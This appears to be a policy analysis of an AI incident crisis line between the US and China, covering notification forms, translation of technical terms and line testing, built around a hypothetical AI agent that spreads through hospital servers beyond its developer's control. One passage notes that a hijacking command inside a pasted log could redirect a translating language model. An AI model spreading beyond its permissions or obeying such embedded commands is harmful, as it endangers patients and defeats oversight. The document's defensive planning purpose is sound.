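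The effect of a political rupture is harder to predict because the few known cases had different outcomes. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended the joint commission that hosted the two countries' cyber talks, but it could still send its election warning through the risk reduction centres in 2016, which favours having several lines. In August 2022, however, Beijing suspended military and civilian contacts in a single announcement. Karson and Koh hope that both governments will fear the same AI risks, so that neither will want to use the channel as a bargaining chip. Separate lines might keep a quarrel over one from closing the others, but they would offer little protection if China's leaders decided to cut off all contact.

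## Message formats agreed in advance

Whichever office answers the line, its duty officer will usually know less about the incident than the engineers fighting it. Governments can partly make up for this by agreeing in advance on a message format, a form that fixes the fields of a notification and what they mean. If the form has a box for the time of the incident, a tired sender is less likely to leave it out, and the receiver knows where to look. The UN's directory of cyber contacts has a template of this kind, but arms-control officials have used such forms for much longer.

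### A missile launch on a form

New START, which has now expired, entered into force in February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The forms in its Annex on Notifications are numbered from 2 to 43 and cover matters as different as a bomber's visit to another region and the flight plan of an inspectors' aeroplane.

Format 15 was used to announce the launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine. Its first line was a code such as ANC/SOA 19-0412/15. The first three letters identified the sending country, and "SOA" linked the message to the treaty. The remaining numbers gave the year, the notification's number in that year's sequence and the format number. An officer who received number 412 after number 410 could tell that 411 was missing. The second line listed any earlier notifications on the same subject.

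Next came the planned date of the launch and the name of the launch area. A yes-or-no field showed whether there was an impact area for the re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry warheads. If there was, the sender gave four pairs of coordinates, or the centre and radius of a circle. Another field showed whether there would be one launch or several. The last field gave any radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit measurements of its flight. There was also space for remarks, and the closing line repeated the code so the receiver could see that the whole message had arrived.

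Nearly every answer was a date, a place, a number or a yes or no, so watch officers could handle the messages without missile engineers. Specialists could study the answers afterwards alongside other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that notifications under START I, an earlier treaty, were meant to help each side understand what its own satellites and other sensors detected.

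An AI form would be harder to fill in than Format 15, because the sender of Format 15 was planning the launch and knew all the answers, while B's engineers are still finding out what the agent is doing.

### When to send a message

Governments also have to agree on which events to report. Washington and Moscow did so in September 1971. In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, published by the U.S. Department of State, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

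Each side would also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of war. Each side had to give advance notice of missile launches that would cross its borders in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side only had to avoid acting in ways that the other might misinterpret, and could send or request information. The hotline was the main channel for urgent messages, and the two sides could use any other channel for the rest.

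The agreement covered "unexplained" incidents, so a government could not delay reporting until it had finished an investigation. The promise about warning systems is the closest to the hospital case because it applied to the side that noticed a problem with its own equipment, whoever had caused it. The agreement did not specify what a message should contain.

Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement. It could include advance notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. These notices would suit a form like Format 15, because the sender would know the facts beforehand. But Ruhl imagines China learning that a laboratory in a third country has built an AI system that is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Neither China nor the United States would own that system, so an agreement that required only a system's owner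 to report it would not cover this case.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies eight criteria to ten AI incidents to see which would call for an international response. Three kinds of event would call for one immediately, before anyone had confirmed any harm: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of control. The idea comes from the WHO's rules, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox.

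The list would work better for A than for B. The company in A can find out whether it has lost control of the agent, but B can see only that laboratory results are not reaching the wards. An AI agreement would therefore need triggers based on effects as well as causes.

### Forms for researchers and regulators

Karson and Koh suggest that the United States and China could build a template from three existing sources: the OECD's common reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank. All three are useful, but they were designed for analysis rather than emergencies.

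The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies and do not include China, published its framework for reporting AI incidents in March 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing sources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

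About ten of the 29 criteria would help a duty officer. They include the description, the submitter, the severity and the type of harm, as well as six optional fields: the date, the country, the system's name and version, the organisation behind it, any critical infrastructure involved and the action taken so far. Other criteria, such as the software's licence terms and the OECD principles at stake, can wait for weeks.

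B would have trouble with two of the mandatory fields. One requires B to classify the AI system's part in the incident, with choices such as "direct cause" and "human error" but no "unknown". The other requires supporting material, which B's engineers may not have had time to collect. The framework has no field for whether the incident is still going on, what the sender wants, or when the sender will write again. These omissions are reasonable in a form meant to help policymakers learn from past harms. Perset and colleagues say other users may make more of the criteria mandatory, so two governments could adapt the form.

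The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm involving AI. It hosts several classification schemes. One, from CSET, has 70 criteria and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. Another has 18 criteria covering what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and its users mark each label "known" or "potential". An emergency form should include both CSET's separation of actual from possible harm and the "known" or "potential" marks, since B's first message will mix facts with suspicions.

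But the full schemes would be far too slow for a hospital engineer in the middle of an attack, who has no time to debate how to classify it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to the whole collection, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Software might do some of this work later. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type of risk and severity. A similar tool could turn B's short message into a long record the next day, and a person would check the result.

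Regulators also allow much more time for reporting than a crisis line could. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines in the EU's AI Act: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In two days, a company can find out a good deal that nobody knows in the first hour.

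The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which governments adopted after Chernobyl, is a better model. Its text, published in the Irish Statute Book, divides reporting into stages. The first notice gives only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The country then sends whatever it has from a longer list, which includes the "assumed or established cause", the weather forecast and the protective measures it has taken. It sends further information at intervals until the emergency ends, so an official can report a suspected cause at once and correct it later.

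### A first message about the hospitals

The message below is only an illustration of what B might send to A. No government has adopted this format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Message B-07, the first about this incident. To confirm it, call our watch centre on the number you already hold. |
| Time | Sent at 07:00 UTC. Hospital engineers noticed the problem at 06:10 UTC. It is still going on. |
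| Severity | Level 3 of 3: wake a specialist and a senior official now. |
| Observed | An AI agent is disabling the network of four hospitals. Laboratory results are not reaching the wards. The agent has moved to three more servers since 06:10. Its connections lead to Company X in your country. |
| Not known | Who gave the agent its task, if anyone did. Whether other copies are running. Whether any patient has come to harm. |
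| Intended? | Cannot tell. (Choices: yes, no, cannot tell.) |
| Containment so far | We have disconnected two servers. The agent is still active on others. |
| Request | Acknowledge this message. Ask Company X to suspend the agent and keep its records. |
| Contact | L. Maren, duty engineer, through our watch centre. |
| Next update | 07:30 UTC, even if nothing has changed. |

The authentication field protects Company X from a hoaxer who wants A to shut it down. A forger could put any telephone number in the message, so A's duty officer must call the one on file. This field reveals almost nothing. The company's engineers can use the times to decide which part of their logs to search, and giving them in UTC, the international reference time, avoids confusion between two time zones. But the times also show that B took 50 minutes to ask for help, which would interest anyone planning another attack.

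The severity level means A's duty officer does not have to decide alone whether to wake anyone. It also shows what B considers an emergency, and a careful attacker might try to stay just below that level.

The "observed" field is for what B's engineers have seen, and a separate field is for what they do not know. Without the second field, A might take B's silence about other copies to mean there are none, or a sender under pressure might guess. These two fields probably reveal the most about B, because they show which parts of the network B can and cannot monitor. If A were warning B about a model from one of A's own companies, the same fields could disclose what an unreleased model can do. A could disclose less by describing the model's effects but not how it got past its safeguards.

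B can choose "cannot tell" under "intended" and so raise the alarm without accusing anyone. The field doesn't require B to name a culprit, so it fits the rule Karson and Koh propose against attribution on the channel. But a single question about intent would be dangerous in a reply. The scientist who wrote that the agent "was acting on instructions" would have had to tick "yes", and B's officials would have read that as a confession too. The reply form should ask about intent in two separate questions, one about A's government and one about anyone else.

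The containment field lists what B has already tried, so that A's engineers do not waste time suggesting it. An attacker who read the field could also learn that disconnecting two servers was not enough to get past B's problem. The request makes it harder for A's duty officer to file the message as information and go back to other work, but it also reveals what B cannot do for itself.

A named contact saves A's specialist from having to search for the right person in B. The name may also interest A's intelligence service, so B may prefer to name whoever is on shift and give no personal number. Promising another message at 07:30 should stop A from calling every few minutes or wondering whether B has stopped talking, but B's engineers then have to interrupt their work at 07:30 to write it.

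B's ministers may still want to add that they "reserve the right to take all necessary measures". The form has no field for threats, so they would have to send that sentence another way.

The nuclear convention lets governments freely use the details they receive unless the sender provided them in confidence. An AI form could let the sender mark individual fields as confidential. This would help keep a company's secrets out of the press, but the receiving government's own hackers could still read them.

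### A scale for severity

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), the best-known nuclear scale, would be a poor model for the severity field. It dates from 1990 and has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. It is meant to tell the public how serious an event is, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns governments not to use it to trigger emergency action. The US nuclear regulator does not require plants to use it when they notify off-site authorities, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

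An INES rating depends on facts that may take time to establish. According to the Spanish industry group Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, countries can publish a provisional rating and later replace it with a final one, explaining any difference. But the scale also covers events in which safety measures failed and nobody was hurt, which is worth copying. An AI version would then count an agent that broke out of its limits but did no damage.

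The existing AI scales also measure harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's work and grades ten types of harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, uses a similar scale, on which catastrophic physical harm means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The hospital attack falls far short of that, and in its first hour, with no known deaths, it might score near the bottom.

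Gomez and colleagues ran into related problems when they scored real incidents. Two incidents, one involving non-consensual deepfakes and the other psychological harm to users of AI systems, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale included no method for combining the categories. In a third incident, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3, although someone who exploited the weakness could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

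A crisis line could avoid most of this by grading each message by the response it needs instead of the harm. Level 1 would mean that someone should read the message in the morning, level 2 that the duty officer should wake a specialist, and level 3 that the duty officer should also wake a senior official. B's duty officer can choose a level without counting casualties. Senders would be tempted to pick level 3 every time, so the two governments would need to review the choices afterwards and complain about the bad ones.

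### Incidents that do not fit the form

The worst AI incident may be one that nobody thought of when they wrote the form. Categories also age quickly. Sidhu and colleagues note that if someone had classified AI systems by technical method before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Constant revision would make old and new records hard to compare, but that matters more to researchers than to a duty officer, so two governments could revise a crisis form every year without losing much.

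They could also avoid tying the fixed fields to a particular technology, because however AI systems change, people will still need to know when something happened, what it is doing and what the sender wants. The illustration has no box for the type of model, and B's engineers can describe anything odd in their own words under "observed".

Arms-control negotiators left room for surprises even though they were dealing with missiles they could count. New START's notification annex provided a remarks field on each numbered form, Format 41 for questions about an unclear notification, and Format 42 for answers and corrections. Format 43 was almost blank and could carry any other message about the treaty. The State Department's message to Moscow after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also depended on a plain sentence that nobody could have put in a form beforehand.

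Someone has to translate free text, and one ambiguous word can mislead the reader. A follow-up call is the best remedy. The nuclear convention requires a country that reports an accident to respond promptly, as far as it reasonably can, when an affected state asks for more information. On an AI line, the form should go first and the call should follow within minutes, so that both people have the same text in front of them. They can then skip the clear fields and discuss what B does not know.

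With this form, A's duty officer could handle the first few minutes of the hospital case without technical training. The officer would call B's watch centre on the number in the file, confirm and log the message, see "level 3" and wake two people. B needed an engineer to write the message, because someone had to trace the agent and notice that it was still moving. A will also need an engineer for its reply, because the duty officer cannot tell from the form whether Company X has really stopped the agent.

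## Translating technical terms

A's duty officer can use B's form only after someone has translated it. The dates and tick-boxes are easy to translate, but B's engineers also describe the agent in sentences, and a linguist who has never worked with AI may choose the wrong meaning for a word. Washington and Moscow have exchanged urgent messages in two languages since 1963, so their direct link is the best example to start with.

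### Each side writes in its own language

Under an annex to the agreement that created the crisis link between Moscow and Washington, Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English (FAS, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963). The receiving side translates. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters so that the Americans could print Russian and the Soviets could print English.

This lets the sender choose every word in a language its leaders know well, while the receiver relies on a translator it employs and trusts. Translators also tend to be more accurate when they work into their own language. Craig Bell, the link's chief American translator from 2004 to 2008, made this point in an interview for *The Hotline* (Richardson 2009). During the 2008 war in Georgia, Bell interpreted telephone calls for America's most senior officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, over a separate voice line.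 He had to put Mullen's words into Russian, and said he would have been much happier translating from Russian into English.

The two governments rejected a telephone in 1963 because their leaders would have depended too much on rapid translation, according to the Arms Control Association. Bell estimated that interpreters convey only 80 to 85 per cent of what a speaker says, and the speaker cannot choose which part gets lost. A translator can reread a written message and ask a colleague to check it. Writing also gives an angry leader time to calm down. Bell ran a text link, which may have influenced his estimate, but his own calls support his argument. He had no coherent memory of the conversation afterwards and had to listen to the tape. At a couple of points he had corrected the Russian interpreter because he could see a misunderstanding coming.

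An AI crisis line also has reason to put text before voice, because its messages may contain server addresses and version numbers that are easy to mishear. But the sender never sees the receiver's translation. If State A's linguist misreads a message from State B, State B may find out only when State A acts unexpectedly. State A's reply should begin by restating what it has understood, for example, "You are telling us that Company X can still stop the agent."

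### The messages of June 1967

During the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages on the link (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). American staff recorded when they received and translated each Soviet message. They first made a quick "sight translation" straight from the Russian and improved it later. The times below come from the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and, for 8 June, from the reprint in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

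| Kosygin's message | Reached Washington | Sight translation ready | Final translation ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 6:10 p.m. | after 2 minutes | after 28 minutes |
| 7 June | 8:23 a.m. | after 6 minutes | after 57 minutes |
| 8 June | 10:15 a.m. | after 13 minutes | after 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 June | 8:52 a.m. | after 8 minutes | no time given |
| 10 June | 9:52 a.m. | after 8 minutes | no time given |
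| 10 June | 11:34 a.m. | after 6 minutes | no time given |

Translation was a small part of the delay. According to the U.S. State Department, Johnson had the 8:52 message in English by 9:05 and approved a reply at 9:30, which his staff transmitted at 9:39. The sight translation took eight of those 47 minutes, and most of the time was spent deciding what to say. The messages were short and political, and a technical one might take longer to translate.

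In that message, the most alarming of the war, Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop fighting within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, which "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". The English version said that Soviet actions might include military ones. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was with Johnson in the White House and checked the Russian text to make sure that it included the words "including military". He later described this in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

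Johnson's advisers then argued about tone. Some worried that too polite a reply would make the Americans seem to be backing down under a threat. Johnson nevertheless sent a calm message. He also approved a suggestion from his defence secretary, McNamara, to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow at once. Johnson could keep his wording mild partly because he was already conveying a threat by moving the fleet.

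McNamara wrote years later that Kosygin had said, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war". Miller quotes both this version and Kosygin's, which is much less blunt. McNamara was paraphrasing from memory, but officials in a crisis also paraphrase messages to one another, so they should keep the translation in front of them while they talk.

Thompson also remembered that before Johnson's first message, the American operators asked the operators in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and were told "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Thompson afterwards that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The archive copy of Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) is addressed to "Chairman Kosygin", so either Thompson misremembered or the operators changed the greeting. If the message format included a fixed greeting,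 a duty officer would not have to ask how to address the recipient.

### Words that could mislead

The two states in the hospital case have no particular language, so suppose that B writes in Chinese and A in English.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, a safety problem suggests an accident and a security problem suggests an attacker. Karson and Koh refer to "AI security incidents" in China's 2025 emergency plan, but "AI safety incidents" would presumably have been just as correct. Translating from English into Chinese causes more trouble. If A writes "this is a safety incident, not a security incident", a hurried translator in B could write that the incident both is and is not *anquan*. A should instead write "this was an accident, and we have found no sign of an attack".

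*Shikong* (失控) literally means "lose control". Karson and Koh translate Xi's phrase *jishu shikong* (技术失控) as "technological loss of control". Chinese speakers also use *shikong* for a skidding car or a crowd that has turned violent. An AI researcher may use it for a system that nobody can stop, while a hospital engineer may just mean that a program is doing things it should not.

Several other words have more than one reading:

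| Word | How a reader could go wrong | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| agent | In English it can also mean a person who acts for someone else, or a spy. One Chinese translation, *daili* (代理), can mean a human representative or a proxy server, while *zhinengti* (智能体) is the usual word for the AI program. | "an AI program run by Company X" |
| weights | "The weights are out" could mean that someone has stolen a model, or that its developer has published it on purpose. | "someone has stolen a copy of the model" |
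| autonomous | It may mean that nobody approved each step, or that nobody gave the system a task at all. The Chinese *zizhu* (自主) can also mean "home-grown", as in a country's own technology. | "nobody approved this action" |
| incident | It can mean anything from a brief fault to an attack. The Chinese *shijian* (事件) is about as broad, while *shigu* (事故) means an accident. | say what happened, and whether the cause is known |

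Karson and Koh chose to call the message a "notification" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. In Chinese, people often use the ordinary word for "report", *baogao* (报告), for what a subordinate submits to a superior, so a proud government might object to sending one to its rival.

Grammar can also cause errors, because Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence when they think it is obvious. A note that reads "have ordered the agent to stop" might mean that B's government gave the order, or that the company did. The linguist has to supply a subject in English and may guess wrong.

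### One sentence, two translations

The sample form in the hospital case avoids *shikong* by listing what the engineers saw. But suppose a tired engineer adds this sentence to it:

X公司的智能体已经失控，正在各医院的服务器之间转移。

One linguist could translate the message as "Company X's agent has escaped control and is moving between the hospitals' servers." Another could replace "escaped control" with "exceeded its permissions." The first translation is closer to the dictionary meaning of *shikong*, but the second is defensible if B's engineers use the word for any program that breaks its rules.

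If A's duty officer reads "escaped", she will assume that Company X cannot stop the agent. She will wake a minister and warn A's own hospitals, and the cybersecurity agency may consider disconnecting the company from the internet. If she reads "exceeded its permissions", she will call the company's night engineer and ask him to suspend an account.

Cutting off the company would do a lot of needless damage if one engineer could have solved the problem, but waiting for that engineer would waste time if copies of the agent were already running elsewhere. B's sentence does not make clear whether the agent still depends on the company's servers, so a better dictionary would not help the linguist. Someone has to ask B, as the scientist did when she took the call.

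### "SI" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

The new US–China channel already has two names, because Washington's list of September 2026 uses "SI incidents" and Beijing's uses "AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list evidently did not do so in English.

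The difference would matter if anyone took the American term literally. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. An ordinary AI agent that disables a hospital network would not qualify, so an officer in Beijing could conclude that the channel does not cover it. People who followed the summit are unlikely to make this mistake, because the two governments were plainly describing the same channel, but a linguist who joins the night shift in two years may not know that.

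American staff will probably have to write "SI", because agencies must use the administration's term. Their Chinese counterparts may go on writing "AI". The two governments could solve this with one line in the instructions for both watch centres, saying that the terms mean the same thing on this channel and that neither side should infer anything from the other's choice.

They still have no agreed definition of "incident", and duty officers would find that harder to work around than two names for the technology.

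### How experts negotiate a glossary

American and Chinese experts have already worked on a shared vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Participants soon found that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions, so they formed a working group on terminology and published a glossary in August 2024. Several of them explained how the glossary came about in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

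The talks stayed private for the first few years. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on how each understood a topic, including the ways AI systems can fail. The teams also discussed fictional accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, made sure nobody could tell whether the country at fault was China or the United States. This probably made it easier to argue about words without defending a government.

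The experts did not agree on everything. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, gave the example of "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about AI weapons. She said they were mapping how technological traditions, security cultures and views of risk shaped each side's understanding, as well as looking for a common definition. The Chinese participants were also more sceptical than their counterparts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, would arrive. Dong traced this partly to philosophy, but she also said many Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on practical applications, which seems a simpler explanation. This scepticism makes "super intelligence" an awkward term to ask them to adopt.

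The Tsinghua team took encouragement from a joint glossary of nuclear terms by the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, said that they published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. In 2011 the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University published agreed definitions of 20 terms for cyber conflict. These definitions did not end the dispute over what to call the subject itself. Russian officials prefer "information security", which can include what people read online, while Americans usually say "cybersecurity" and mean the protection of computers and networks.

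Governments cannot spend ten years on a glossary for an AI crisis line, so they could start with perhaps thirty words that affect whom a duty officer wakes, and leave "artificial general intelligence" for later. They also don't have to agree on every definition. If an entry explains that B's engineers use *shikong* for any program that breaks its rules, A's linguist can use the entry even if A's scientists dislike the definition.

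### Machine translation

A government short of linguists will be tempted to use machine translation, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center was in 2023. No published test found so far measures how well any system translates urgent messages about AI incidents, so the evidence is indirect.

Brookings staff barely reviewed the automated transcript of their webinar before publishing it. A speaker's call to keep a "human in the loop" became "humor in the loop", and the five powers' "nuclear terms" became "nuclear atoms". Any reader would notice those errors. A worse one is harder to spot because it is grammatical. The transcript says Xiao hoped to "avoid means of communication", when she must have meant nearly the opposite, that she hoped to avoid miscommunication.

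These are speech recognition errors from January 2025, not translation errors, and newer systems may well do better. They matter most for a voice line, where a program has to recognize the words correctly before it can translate them. With written text, the greater danger is a fluent translation that hides a choice between possible meanings. A program that translates *shikong* as "escaped control" may not show that another reading exists, unless someone has set it up to list alternatives.

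Using AI to translate messages during an AI incident adds further risks. If the translation system runs on Company X's model, A could lose it by ordering the company to shut down its servers. B may also paste part of the agent's log into the message, including the hidden command that hijacked the agent. A language model translating the log might follow that command too, and omit or change a sentence. If the system sends the message to an outside company's servers, the government also loses control over who can access a confidential warning.

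A could reduce these risks by running the translation program on an isolated computer, choosing a model from a different developer, and preventing the program from sending messages. The program would then produce a useful first draft for a linguist who reads the original, but it would be a poor replacement for the linguist, who is the only person on the shift able to notice its mistakes.

### What a linguist on shift needs to know

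Bell thought that a linguist who could reliably work at level 3 on the US government's language scale, roughly professional working ability, could translate official messages. He trained his staff on harder material so that real messages would seem easy. One text included the words "horses, people", which made no sense until a translator traced them to a poem by Lermontov, where they describe the chaos of battle. For an AI line, the training texts should include engineers' logs, company incident reports and the abrupt messages that people write when a system is failing.

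Bell's office also had a sensible routine for checking translations. In a crisis, the duty translator's first draft would go straight to the president, and other translators could review it afterwards. For test messages, the translator on the next shift checked the translation and the chief certified it. An AI crisis line could do the same, as long as any correction reached everyone who had acted on the first draft.

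Translators also need access to their reference works. The Pentagon's security filters sometimes blocked the Russian websites that Bell's staff used to look up words, and he eventually got a separate internet connection. When an AI agent is spreading, security staff may cut off much more than these websites, so the linguist should keep the glossary on paper.

Above all, the linguist needs to know enough about AI to recognise when a word choice would change what the duty officer does. For the engineer's sentence about *shikong*, the note to A's duty officer could be as short as "Either the company can't stop it, or it is breaking its rules. I have asked B which."

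## Test calls and exercises

A linguist in state A can ask state B what a word means only if the line works and someone in B answers. A test can check that the equipment works, that the right person answers, or that the two sides can solve a problem together. A line can pass one of these checks and fail another. The Defense Telephone Link, for example, worked for test calls but not in crises.

### Checking the equipment

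The first test message on the Washington–Moscow link, sent from Washington on 30 August 1963, read "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890." The Arms Control Association explains that it used every letter and number key so the operators could see whether each one worked. *In case of emergency the Washington-Moscow hotline turns 50* reports that the two sides have tested the link every hour since then. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that the Pentagon sent a message every even hour and the Soviets every odd hour. That comes to about 4,400 messages a year from each side.

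The staff needed harmless texts to send as tests. The Americans used Shakespeare, Mark Twain, encyclopedias and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets used Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia and someone in Moscow might have taken offence.

The interval between tests determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the channel from Moscow failed, Washington would notice within two hours, when the next test message did not arrive. With a weekly test, a fault would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. The early link needed frequent checks because its cable crossed several countries. A Finnish farmer once ploughed it up, and a bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen.

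A computer could check an AI crisis line every minute without taking up anyone's time. But an AI incident could damage the line itself, which a nuclear notification could not do. An agent spreading through government networks may reach the watch centre, or security staff may disconnect the centre to protect it. Both governments would therefore need a back-up on a separate network, and their staff would need to work an occasional shift using only the back-up.

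Operators in Washington and Moscow have been able to discuss technical problems by chat since 2007. An AI line should have a similar chat channel so that, if one state's messages stop during an incident, the other can find out whether the connection has broken or the first state has decided to stop talking.

### Finding out who answers

The best figures on whether people reply come from the UN's global directory of cyber contacts. Governments can list diplomatic contacts, who handle the political side of a cyber incident, and technical contacts, who deal with the attack itself. States agreed to create the directory in 2022, and 92 had nominated contacts when it opened on 9 May 2024, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). By October 2025 more than 120 countries had joined, according to *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025),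 from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which manages the directory, emails every contact twice a year and asks them to confirm that the message arrived. Officials call this a "ping" test. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) transcribes a meeting at which the office gave the results of its test on 10 December 2024, when 112 states had registered 281 contacts.

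| Result | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Replied within 48 hours | 179 (64 per cent) |
| Replied late | 22 (8 per cent) |
| Did not reply | 67 (24 per cent) |

The office did not explain why these figures leave 13 contacts unaccounted for. It also found that every contact replied in 46 states, only some replied in another 46, and none replied in the remaining 20. A government that could wait two days or longer would therefore have reached at least one contact in 92 of the 112 states.

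An AI crisis line would need an answer within minutes. Dominioni gives the ping test deadline as 24 hours, not 48, but even 24 hours would be much too slow for the hospitals. The directory was never meant to be a staffed emergency line, so the figures are more useful as evidence of how quickly a contact list becomes unreliable. Seven months after the launch, almost a quarter of the contacts did not reply.

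Some of the contacts who did not reply may have changed jobs. Others may have missed the email because it went to their junk mail, and the office asked contacts to save its address to prevent this in future tests. It also apologised for running the test so close to Christmas, although an AI agent could cause a crisis at that time of year too. When contacts fail to reply, the office writes to their country's mission in New York so that the country can update its details. This follow-up is more useful than the response rate because it gets dead addresses off the list before someone needs to use them.

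A paid duty officer on a line between two governments should do far better on test calls than the people in the directory, most of whom presumably have other jobs. But the same officer might answer several lines. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Vanuatu's delegate said that the same few officials often had to run every channel their country had joined, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. One person could pass a separate test on each line and still be unable to cope if two rang at once. Testers could check for this by calling two lines at the same time.

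Argentina's delegate told the same meeting that ping tests would not be enough, because states also need the confidence to use the directory when something happens. Confirming an email shows only that the address works. In an AI line's daily test, staff could provide slightly more information, such as the name of the specialist on call that night.

### Working on a problem together

The UN held its first simulation for the directory's contacts in March 2025. The plan was for three-hour online sessions in English about a fictional cyber incident. Each state could send up to two people, who took either the diplomatic or the technical role and contacted one another to work out what had happened. Staff from the disarmament office, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, helped run it.

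The organisers planned two sessions for the Americas, Europe and Africa and two for Asia and the Pacific, to suit different time zones. American and Chinese officials would normally have been in different sessions, but a real call between Washington and Beijing will always fall outside office hours in at least one of the two capitals.

The disarmament office also circulated an example message template that month. States still have not agreed on a standard one, according to Dominioni, and using any template will remain voluntary. At the July 2026 meeting, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate asked for templates that would not slow people down in an emergency, and for regular simulations that include computer emergency teams as well as the listed contacts. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia announced its own proposal for cyber exercises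 under UN auspices, aimed at developing countries.

The IAEA has a more developed system for nuclear accidents, with three levels of ConvEx exercise. In a ConvEx-1, the agency simply contacts countries and measures how quickly they respond. A ConvEx-2 practises one part of an emergency, such as filling in the notification form or asking other countries for help. A ConvEx-3 simulates a whole accident. A country can learn from a ConvEx-1 that nobody answers its telephone, and fix the problem before a ConvEx-3, which costs more and involves dozens of countries.

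The latest ConvEx-3 took place on 24 and 25 June 2025. It simulated a severe accident and release of radioactive material at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant, lasted 36 hours, and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Countries had to coordinate what they told the public, how they protected people on both sides of a border, and how they treated casualties. The IAEA also used an expanded social media simulator to test how they would communicate with the public in real time.

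Carlos Torres Vidal, an IAEA official, said afterwards that the exercise "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation in nuclear emergency preparedness" (Ednews, 2025). A government planning an AI line would learn more from knowing how long each country took to reply and which messages people misread. The agency planned a technical meeting where participants would share such lessons, as it had done after the 2005 exercise, which Romania also hosted. By July of that year, officials from the participating countries were discussing a draft report with recommendations, according to an IAEA record.

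In the 2025 exercise, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body, had the job of surveying what governments outside Romania decided to do. This was useful because two governments can react differently to the same accident even when communication is good. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres away. In an AI incident, one government might suspend a company's agents while another leaves them running.

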